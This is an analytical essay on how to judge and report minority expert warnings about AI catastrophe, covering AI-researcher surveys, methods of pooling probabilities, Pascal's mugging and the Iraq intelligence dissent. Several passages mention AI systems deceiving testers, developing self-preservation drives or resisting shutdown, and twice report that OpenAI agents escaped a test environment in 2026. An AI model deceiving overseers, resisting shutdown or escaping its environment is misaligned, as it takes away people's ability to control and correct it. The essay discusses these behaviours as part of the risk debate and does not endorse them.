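Duesberg's credentials let his mistake do great harm. He was a leading voice on the AIDS panel convened by Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president, whose government was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths. Deniers continued to rely on Duesberg's reputation. In *An AIDS-Denialist Online Community on a Russian Social Networking Service*, researchers found that members cited him far more often than any other scientist.

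### Doubt made to order

Duesberg seems to have believed what he said, but companies can also pay for dissent. In 1954 American cigarette makers set up a committee to fund research on smoking and health, and for decades they presented the link with cancer as an open question. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

Opponents of action on climate change used petitions to suggest that many scientists agreed with them. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which had 105 names. Many of those listed worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed.

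The Oregon Petition was much bigger, claiming 31,072 signers by 2008, but Anderson shows that this number meant little. Only about 1,400 signers, or 4.5 percent, claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When a magazine randomly sampled 30 of these, it found one active climate researcher and six people who said they would not sign again. The organisers had sent out the petition with a report formatted to look like an article from the Academy of Sciences' journal. Anderson adds that fossil-fuel industries funded a lot of climate denial.

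This imitation probably helped to mislead the public, which, according to the *Consensus Handbook* (2024), underestimates how far climate scientists agree.

Surveys of scientists who publish on climate found very few dissenters, and a list of names could not change that. But surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI venues did find an alarmed minority. *Pacing the Frontier* is also a list of names, but its signers work for the companies whose technology they were describing.

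### Putting alarmed AI researchers to the test

On a favourable reading, the alarmed researchers do well. Hinton and Bengio are on the top rung of Anderson's ladder, at least as experts on how AI works. In 2024 they and 23 co-authors published their concerns in the journal *Science*, where other scientists could answer them. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity. Some of the group's expectations have also begun to come true. Worried researchers had long said that AI systems might slip out of their makers' control, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment.

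The survey also has critics. Van Erven called its questions on extinction "baseless speculation". Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and pointed out that they weren't asked to justify their predictions. Others distrust the survey because some of its funders are close to effective altruism, a movement whose backers also pay for campaigns about AI risk. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the survey had again left out the leading conferences on AI ethics.

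The critics could also cite Goldman's warning that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to win funding. They could cite Anderson too, who counts it against people if they take their ideas to the press before making their case to other experts, since much of the early argument about AI catastrophe appeared on blogs and internet forums.

Claims that AI could cause a catastrophe can be partly tested, though critics say they can't be. Nobody can observe extinction in advance, but researchers can check steps in the argument, such as whether AI systems deceive their testers or try to avoid being switched off. The results would make a catastrophe seem more or less likely but wouldn't settle the question. The claim that there is no danger can't be fully tested either, because today's systems could be harmless and later ones deadly.

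The criticism that alarmed experts form a closed circle applies more to people who work full-time on AI risk than to the survey respondents. Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about the subject, so the alarmed 38 percent can't all belong to one small community. But if most of the 38 percent have not studied the arguments closely, their opinions are less informed, even if they are more independent.

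By these tests, the alarmed minority is not a fringe. Evidence refuted Duesberg's claim, but none has refuted the main claim of the alarmed researchers. That counts only a little in their favor, because there has been no decisive test of their claim. Their claims also vary widely in strength. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent needs only to show that it is a serious possibility, but one who puts it at 99 percent must show that nearly every objection fails, and has much less evidence than that requires.

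### Do the worried know more?

If concern about AI catastrophe grew with knowledge, as acceptance of human-caused warming does among climate scientists, that would support the alarmed side. Severin Field looked for this pattern in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, about 10 percent of those he contacted. He asked how well they knew several AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

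Field's abstract reports that only 21 percent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in his results, 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Sixty-three percent had either never heard of it or had *only* heard of it, so at least 37 percent must have heard of it.

The least concerned experts tended to know the least. The better people knew the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

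The table gives the average answers of three groups, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

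Safety researchers differed greatly from the other respondents, but there were very few of them. Their averages are all consistent with a group of seven people, and most of them came from the fellowship that paid for the survey. If those seven knew instrumental convergence well, they alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if knowing the term made no difference to the opinions of the other eighty or so. The link between knowledge and concern may therefore reflect little more than the difference between people who work on AI safety and people who don't.

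Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The causation could just as plausibly run the other way, because people who are already worried have a reason to study AI safety, and people who find the subject unconvincing have a reason to stop. Astrologers know more about astrology than astronomers do, but their belief in it is not good evidence that it works. Specialists' views are stronger evidence in climate science, because people enter the field for many reasons and do not need to believe in human-caused warming to spend a career in it.

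In a small experiment within his survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and very different readings had similar effects. A few minutes' reading evidently does not make sceptics worry, though years of study might. A better test would survey students before and after a course on AI safety, including those who dropped out.

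People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Most participants barely knew the term "instrumental convergence," but 51 percent agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control. The more worried experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each side can point to gaps in the other's knowledge.

### Galileo and the majority

Ridicule does not show whether a minority is right, because dissenters tend to be ridiculed either way. People who defend a dismissed minority often say that everyone laughed at Galileo too, but his case is useful because other people could check what he had seen. In 1611 Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed his observations with their own telescopes, although they did not accept that the Earth moves.

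"Most experts disagree" is a better argument, but its strength depends on how the experts reached their view. Medical researchers reject Duesberg's claim because of many studies, any of which could have come out in his favour. AI researchers who think catastrophe unlikely have no comparable body of results. Their field has no settled method for estimating the danger, so they rely mostly on judgement, as the alarmed researchers do. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the great majority of a varied group of experts agree, and Goldman would not let a modest majority decide the matter. By either standard, the fact that 62 percent of researchers gave lower estimates does not show that the other 38 percent are wrong.

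## When should the majority's doubt not settle the question?

Even if most experts are right that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, guarding against one may still be sensible. Most people who buy fire insurance expect never to have a fire, and most of them are right, but buying it is still reasonable. A majority of experts can settle whether a catastrophe is likely, but whether it is worth guarding against also depends on how bad it would be and how much money and effort it would take to prevent.

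### Ten experts and one precaution

Suppose a government asks ten experts for the chance of a disaster that would do 100 billion dollars of damage. Six say 0.1 percent, three say 10 percent and one says 50 percent. A precaution that costs 1 billion dollars would certainly prevent the disaster. If the disaster has probability p, the precaution saves p × 100 billion dollars on average, so it pays when p is above 1 percent, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. Forecasters call this the cost-loss model.

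To use the threshold, the government has to pool the ten answers into one probability. The median is 0.1 percent, because the fifth and sixth answers are both 0.1. The mean is (6 × 0.1 + 3 × 10 + 1 × 50) ÷ 10 = 8.06 percent.

A third method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. As odds, 0.1 percent is 1 to 999, 10 percent is 1 to 9, and 50 percent is 1 to 1. The product of the ten odds is (1/999)⁶ × (1/9)³ × 1, and its tenth root is about 1/122. Odds of 1 to 122 are a probability of 1 ÷ 123, or about 0.8 percent.

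| Method | Pooled probability | Average loss prevented | Net result of paying $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | $0.1 billion | $0.9 billion lost |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.8% | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion lost |
| Mean | 8.1% | $8.1 billion | $7.1 billion gained |

Every row uses the same expert answers, so whether the precaution is worth buying depends on the pooling method. The method makes no difference if a precaution costs less than 0.1 percent of the loss, when it is worth buying under all three methods, or more than 8.1 percent, when it is worth buying under none. A precaution that works only partly needs a higher probability of catastrophe to be worth buying. If this one removed just a tenth of the risk, the probability would have to be above 10 percent, and no method gives a figure that high.

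### What each method assumes

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each pooling rule gives exactly the right answer. Averaging is right when one of several alternatives holds and nobody knows which. In the paper's example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30 percent chance of being true if it refers to one city with that name and an 80 percent chance if it refers to the other. If the speaker is equally likely to mean either city, the chance that the claim is true is 55 percent.

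*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues for taking the mean of experts' probabilities. If six of ten experts put the risk at 0.1 percent, three at 10 percent and one at 50 percent, and each is equally likely to be the one who is right, the overall risk is the mean of their estimates, about 8 percent. The essay also argues that decisions should be based on probabilities because the average loss rises in proportion to them. Whether one expert says 1 or 3 percent therefore matters much more than whether another says 0.01 percent or something far smaller.

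The main argument for the geometric mean, set out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), is that it gives due weight to low estimates. A reader of the online essay gave the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another reader answered with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason that any given sequence is rare and say 1 in 100 million, but the tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them alone whether the outlier is right.

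Taking low estimates seriously also gives them a lot of influence. If one of the six calm experts said one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the mean would barely change, but the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 0.8 to 0.2 percent. A single answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers, and a quarter of AI Impacts' respondents in 2022 answered zero.

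The geometric mean has a good record on questions with known answers. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. This is weaker evidence about disasters, because events with a one-in-a-thousand chance happen so rarely that we can hardly ever tell which method was wrong.

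If experts have independent evidence, both kinds of average are wrong. Suppose two people start at 50 percent, gather separate evidence and each arrive at 25 percent. Their combined estimate should be 10 percent, because each has found a reason for doubt that the other lacks. If they had started at 10 percent and each risen to 25, it should be 50 percent. For the ten experts, the result depends heavily on the starting point. If they all began at 1 percent, their combined evidence would put the risk at about 0.13 percent, but if they all began at 0.1 percent, it would put the risk close to 100 percent. AI researchers mostly read the same papers and study similar systems, so multiplying their evidence would count much of it many times.

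Tammet and colleagues also show why the choice of method matters most when stakes are unequal. With two forecasts, the mean, the geometric mean and the multiplied odds always fall on the same side of 50 percent, so all three lead to the same decision for anyone whose threshold for acting is 50 percent. In a simulation where the two forecasters had independent evidence, averaging added no expense when the precaution cost half of the possible loss, but it raised the avoidable expense by about 10 percent when the precaution cost a fifth. The threshold for guarding against a catastrophe may be far below a fifth.

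### Reasons to heed the four

The mean does not have to give every expert equal weight. Suppose the government is 95 percent sure that the six calm experts, who average 0.1 percent, are right, and the other four average 20 percent. The pooled probability is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1.1 percent. The precaution is still worth taking, because it costs 1 billion dollars and going without it could cost 100 billion. A government can therefore reasonably act on the minority's warning even if it thinks the majority is almost certainly right.

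A real estimate shows how easy it is to confuse the two questions. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, but argued that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and preferred to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. In the same way, the risk in the ten-expert example is more likely than not 0.1 percent, if each expert is equally likely to be right. But a government that has to decide before it knows who is right must also allow for the less likely possibilities.

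Another reason to listen to the minority is that a government can usually stop a needless precaution but cannot undo a catastrophe, so it is worth paying to find out who is right while there is time. If research could show which expert's figure is correct, then six times out of ten the government would learn that the risk is 0.1 percent and skip the precaution. Otherwise it would buy it. Its average cost would be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46 billion dollars instead of 1 billion, so the research would be worth up to 0.54 billion. If all ten experts had said 8 percent, the mean would have been almost the same, but this research would have been worth nothing because there would have been no disagreement to resolve.

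The risk of irreversible harm can also be a reason against a precaution. If slowing AI delayed a medical treatment, people could die waiting for it.

A median can hide nearly all of this disagreement. If the four alarmed experts became certain of disaster, the median would still be 0.1 percent, and a government relying on it would still skip the precaution.

### Reasons to discount them

All these calculations treat the experts' figures as meaningful. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the figures are guesses. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by using physics to extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones. Nobody has comparable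 past events or a reliable theory for human extinction caused by AI. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably suggest a very low risk, but only from today's systems.

Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts, who disagreed more about subjects with no historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities, than about subjects with one, such as cybercrime. We would expect this if experts' agreement comes partly from historical records.

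A forecaster's success on other questions would not help much in judging their estimates of small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show that the other was better. In the ten-expert example, a forecaster with that habit would put every danger at or above the threshold, however remote. The same scoring rule infinitely penalizes anyone who gives zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to overestimate.

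Experts may also take their opinions from one another. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a high estimate of doom has become a badge of identity among some who work on AI safety. They add that published medians give later forecasters a figure to copy. But copying can favour either side. If the six calm experts were all repeating one colleague, they should count as one, and the mean would rise from 8 to 16 percent. If the four alarmed experts were all repeating a colleague who said 10 percent, the mean would fall to 1.5 percent, which is still above the threshold.

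Acting on small probabilities also produces many false alarms. If a hundred separate dangers each had an 8 percent chance of causing a disaster like the one in the example, governments that guarded against all of them would spend 100 billion dollars and prevent about eight disasters, worth 800 billion. About 92 of the precautions would be unnecessary. The spending would be worthwhile if the mean was right, but if the true chance was 0.8 percent, governments would lose about 20 billion dollars on average. Precautions may also burden people who don't benefit from them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of limits on openly released AI models, which would burden the people and companies that stand to gain from using those models.

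### The mugger who forgot his gun

Another weakness of the threshold is that anyone can make it as low as they like by naming a large enough loss, because it is the cost divided by the loss. If the disaster would do 100 trillion dollars of damage, the same precaution is worth its cost at any probability above 0.001 percent. Even the calm experts' estimate of 0.1 percent is a hundred times that, so their doubts no longer affect the decision.

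Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger treats the money as worth one happy day and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. On average, Pascal would gain 100 happy days for the one he gives up. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer, relying on the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect humanity's long-term future.

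A small group of experts could pressure a government into acting by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous catastrophe, as in Pascal's mugging. But the probabilities in the AI debate are much larger than that. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argues that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks, so risks at least that likely should not raise this worry. Even the 0.1 percent estimated by the less worried experts is a thousand times higher than one in a million.

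Even a high probability of disaster does not remove the problem entirely. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* argues that the decision should depend on the chance that the *action* makes a difference. If the ten experts all put the risk at 50 percent, but the precaution had only a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing the disaster, paying for it would be much like handing over the wallet. One commenter replied that the worry disappears if many such actions together would change the risk substantially.

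One can also make up remote stories against precaution, such as that slowing AI would leave humanity without a vaccine for some future plague. Without evidence for either side's story, there is no reason to think the precaution reduces the danger more than it increases it. A vast possible loss should therefore count only to the extent that someone can give reasons to think it might happen and that the precaution would help.

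### Can governments do without the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in 2024 that governments should ignore surveys that pool researchers' guesses. They argued that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that an average of guesses does not provide one. They pointed out that people interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. In the ten-expert example, that would be fifteen times the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor thought restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, so they wanted policies that would help even if the risk was negligible.

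Katja Grace answers this kind of criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ. She writes that nobody can avoid guessing, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology is already a bet on how good or bad its effects will be. In her view, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. She also considers the survey figures rough, and thinks they are often a better reason for urgent, careful analysis than for acting on the exact numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise treats subjective estimates as useful for setting priorities, though nobody has access to an objective probability.

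In the ten-expert example, Grace is right that a government cannot avoid a guess. If it rejects the precaution because it considers the risk too low, it is acting as if the probability were below 1 percent, even if it never mentions a figure. The six experts who say 0.1 percent have no better track record than the three who say 10 percent. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's site, then called AI Snake Oil. If the risk is so uncertain, he asked, how could they be confident that restrictions would increase it? And shouldn't policies also be helpful if the risk is *high*? In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a political principle about who must justify themselves, and it does not make the lower estimates more accurate.

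Their preference for policies that help anyway works well for some precautions. Suppose the 1-billion-dollar precaution also brought 950 million dollars of other benefits, such as protection against ordinary hackers. Its net cost would be 50 million dollars, the threshold would fall to 0.05 percent, and the precaution would be worthwhile under all three methods of pooling, so the government would not need to decide which experts to believe. But this preference gives little guidance about an expensive precaution with no other use, which is where the choice between the experts matters most.

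Another commenter on the essay noticed that the estimates may already assume precautions. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity is low partly because people would try to deflect it, so it would be a mistake to cite that low figure as a reason not to try. If the six calm experts said 0.1 percent because they assumed the government would take the precaution, their answer is no argument against taking it. A survey meant to guide policy should ask experts to estimate the risk with and without the policy, as Saeri and colleagues did for "practical safeguards" in general.

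Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed the emphasis of their view of AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, set out their view that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a potential superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, though they think human institutions will limit how fast society changes. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research and plan to test for it regularly. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want many kinds of defence against AI risks, with much more attention to society's ability to withstand harm.

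In a separate note in 2026, Narayanan wrote that humans can stay in control as long as they remain involved at enough points in AI research. A closed loop, in which AI improves itself without them, could break that control, and he thinks it is a better target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power. He gave no probability. Other people can examine each step of his argument about how control could be lost, so a government could find it persuasive without choosing between a mean and a median. But a rule against closed loops could delay useful discoveries, and a government would still have to guess whether the danger was likely enough to justify the delay.

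## How can a minority view be reported without distortion?

A government can weigh a minority's view only if somebody reports it accurately. Official bodies sometimes try to ensure this by publishing dissent beside their main conclusions. A well-known example is an American assessment of Iraq's weapons, in which most experts were alarmed and the minority was not.

### The dissent on Iraq

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly assessed Iraq's weapons programmes. The National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) open by predicting that Iraq, if left unchecked, "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade". A note directly after that sentence refers readers to the end of the summary, where the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) dissents. "Most agencies" thought that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, but INR considered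 the evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment".

INR gave its reasons in two paragraphs. The majority relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which it thought were parts of centrifuges for enriching uranium. INR thought the tubes were far more likely meant for artillery rockets. Energy Department experts had found them poorly suited to centrifuges, Iraq wanted very large numbers of them, and it had made unusually little effort to hide the purchases. INR still believed Iraq was making "at least a limited effort" to pursue nuclear weapons and might be doing more.

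A reader could therefore see who disagreed, about what and why. The summary also recorded a partial dissent that a count of agencies would have hidden. The Energy Department agreed that Iraq had restarted its programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. In a vote it would have sided with the majority, although its own experts rejected the majority's main evidence. A survey of AI researchers would miss this kind of disagreement if it collected only their probability estimates and not their reasons.

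INR's other doubt was much harder to find. On page 24 of the full estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium ore. INR called the claims about uranium from Africa "highly dubious", but that comment is on page 84, in an annex about aluminium tubes. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress, citing the British government, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. When critics challenged the claim that summer, White House officials said that neither he nor Condoleezza Rice had read the whole estimate. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the summary, which included INR's first dissent but not its second.

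A week before Congress voted on using force in Iraq, the CIA released an unclassified version of the intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) later found "striking differences" between it and the classified text. The public version said that "most" analysts thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and that "some" thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for conventional weapons. It did not name INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, or mention its doubts about the nuclear programme as a whole. Before the Challenger launch, the word "some" had also made the opposition of nearly all Thiokol's engineers sound like the concern of a few.

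The White House released the key judgments and parts of the dissents on 18 July 2003 (National Security Archive, 2006), nine months after the agencies had finished the estimate and four months after the invasion. An appendix published by the Parliament of Australia marks the words missing from the first public version. Even after this release, journalists could still omit the qualification. CBS News' *WMD War Heats Up* began by reporting that the assessment cited "compelling evidence" of an attempt to restart the programme, but the original sentence begins with "Most agencies believe".

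American inspectors later found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the programme, so INR had been right to doubt it. But INR did not dissent in the summary from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which also proved wrong. Stuart Cohen, then acting head of the council that produced the estimate, argued in a defence reprinted by ProCon that the agencies had been "on solid ground" in how they reached their judgements. Because INR had put its reasons in writing, people could compare them with the majority's once the facts were known.

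### "Some experts" and "others"

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest equivalent for AI. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who have criticised the estimates behind such warnings.

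Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that expert opinion "varies greatly" on how likely AI systems are to escape human control in a way that makes regaining it impossible or extremely costly. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to "merit attention due to their high potential severity".

Many of the worried experts don't expect a catastrophe, but they think that even a fairly small chance of one deserves attention. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, whether the systems will tend to use those abilities harmfully, and where people will deploy them. Sceptics argue that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A reader who knows this can tell which new evidence should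 change her mind. For example, if AI agents learn to work unsupervised for months, the sceptics' argument about abilities becomes weaker.

This wording is weak because "some" and "others" give no numbers, and pairing them suggests two camps of similar size. Survey figures were available. On the closest question in the 2023 survey, about human inability to control AI, 51 percent of respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more. One sentence could have given that figure, with a warning that slightly different questions produced lower ones.

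The executive summary mentions disagreement among economists in its paragraph on jobs, but its paragraph on loss of control doesn't mention any disagreement among experts. Someone who reads no further learns only that current systems lack the necessary abilities and are improving. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* does include the disagreement, noting that experts' views "vary widely". Anyone who repeats the statement about current systems should also give its date, because Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025 and could not consider the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment.

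### A consensus and a dismissal

Two publications from 2025 err in opposite directions. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the 38 percent figure in support of "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, wrote the proposal. It reports the figure accurately, including the words "at least" and the assumption that machines will outperform humans at every task, but the figure does not show a broad consensus. The proposal's own introduction says that experts "differ in their assessment of the situation".

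The survey does support the weaker claim that 58 percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The 70 percent who wanted more priority for AI safety research are less useful evidence, because Grace and colleagues defined such research broadly. Their definition included making algorithms easier to interpret and, for some respondents, reducing bias, so a researcher could want more of this work without fearing misaligned AI.

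The treaty proposal's main argument is that a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. That would be a reason to act even if only a minority of experts put the chance that high, so the proposal did not need a consensus. Overstating the agreement gave critics an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the proposal.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation made the opposite error in an article whose title asked whether AI researchers are concerned about an existential threat and answered "Our survey suggests not". The evidence was a question about each researcher's single greatest worry, which can't show how many are concerned about existential risk to a lesser degree. In the article itself, Ananya Karanam is more careful, acknowledging that the 3 percent figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. She concludes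 that most respondents "were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios", which the survey does support. An accurate title would have been "Few AI researchers name extinction as their greatest worry".

In the same survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87 percent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 percent thought the risks were greater. This doesn't necessarily support the original title, because researchers can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a serious chance of disaster.

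In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48 percent of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. People who held both views were about 33 percent of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48). Since 58 percent of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, more than half of those who did also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

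Even a fair sentence can hide this overlap. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that "a majority remains optimistic" while a "non-negligible proportion (37.8% to 51.4%)" sees at least a 10 percent chance of consequences as serious as human extinction. This wording is much better than that of the other two publications because it gives the threshold and mentions the majority. But "while" suggests that the optimists and the worried are different people. The range also combines answers to four questions, and on one of them the worried group was a majority.

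### Five versions of one result

The 38 percent figure comes from 2,704 answers to the question about AI's long-run effects. A writer could report it in any of these ways.

| | Version | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts agree that AI threatens human survival. | 7 |
| 2 | Most AI researchers are not worried about human extinction. | 9 |
| 3 | More than a third of AI researchers see a risk of human extinction from AI. | 15 |
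| 4 | In 2023, 38 percent of AI researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would be extremely bad for humanity in the long run. | 27 |
| 5 | In a 2023 survey of people who had recently published in leading AI venues, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that machines able to outperform humans at every task would be extremely bad for humanity, for example by causing its extinction. Another 20 percent put the chance between 5 and 10 percent, and 42 percent put it below 5. Worried researchers argue that such machines might pursue goals nobody intended and resist being shut down. | 78 |

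The survey supports neither of the first two versions. Version 1 describes an agreement that the survey did not find, and version 2 describes a feeling that the question did not measure. A researcher who answered 5 percent might be very worried.

Version 3 is literally true but misleading, because it drops the threshold. Thirty-eight percent of the researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, but at least 58 percent saw some risk. Version 3 therefore understates how many saw a risk, and it could lead readers to assume that the rest saw none.

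Version 4 is the first sound one, because it adds the year, the survey and the threshold. Of these, the threshold ("at least a 10 percent chance") probably reduces the impact most, since "38 percent see a risk of extinction" sounds much more alarming. But without it, readers can't tell whether the researchers meant one chance in ten or one in a million.

A reader who has seen Sandle's report of majority support for slowing or stopping the most advanced AI could think version 3 contradicts it. Version 4 also prevents this confusion by giving the year of the 38 percent figure and the question asked, both of which differ from those in Sandle's report.

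A report of a forecast should also name the event being forecast. In a 2026 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. "Experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not" would be a fair summary of that result, but many people would take it to mean something far worse than 50 deaths.

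Version 5 adds 51 words to version 4. The first 17 describe who answered, what machines they had to imagine, and what "extremely bad" could mean. They make the sentence harder to read, but they also narrow the claim, because respondents estimated the chance of disaster on the assumption that such machines exist. Specialists need these details, but general readers could manage without most of them.

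The next 18 words give the other respondents' answers. A reader who thought experts were united in alarm will see that 42 percent put the chance below 5 percent, and one who thought everyone outside the 38 percent dismissed the danger will see that a fifth of all respondents put it at 5 percent or a little more.

The last 16 words give reasons, which restores some of the force lost by adding the numbers. The survey did not ask people to justify their estimates, so the reasons come from Bengio and colleagues' account of how misaligned systems might behave. Version 5 therefore attributes them to "worried researchers" in general rather than to the 38 percent. Putting the numbers before the reasons may also help, since one experiment found that people examined a minority's arguments more closely when they learned its size first.

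A news article should also give the other side's reasons, which takes another 16 words: "Others doubt that AI will gain the necessary abilities or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour." This may weaken the warning more than anything else, because many people in Grace and Young's first poll became less worried after reading counterarguments. Without it, however, the article gives only the minority's case. The article should also mention, if only in a later paragraph, that about one in seven of the researchers invited took part.

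### A headline and a speech

A headline has no room for 78 words, but it can keep the share and the threshold: "Nearly four in ten AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of AI catastrophe". A smaller line below could add, "The rest gave lower estimates in a 2023 survey". Counting people in tens and giving the risk as a percentage may make readers less likely to confuse the two numbers, though nobody seems to have tested this. The headline also rounds 38% up to 40% and replaces the survey's "extremely bad" with "catastrophe", so the article should give the exact wording early.

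A single average would be shorter, but it wouldn't show how many researchers are alarmed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that researchers in the 2023 survey estimated "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The question also covered permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, so the mean makes the typical researcher seem almost three times as worried as she was.

Listeners can't reread a sentence, so a speaker needs something simpler, such as "Most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 thought a catastrophe unlikely, but nearly four in ten put the chance at 10 percent or more." This gives both sides. The word "but" can make the two groups sound separate, even though someone who puts the chance at 10 percent also thinks a catastrophe unlikely, just not unlikely enough to ignore. Replacing "but" with "and" avoids some of that confusion, though it makes the sentence flatter.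 If the speaker has time for one more sentence, she should give a reason for the concern, because listeners can think about a reason but can do little with another percentage.
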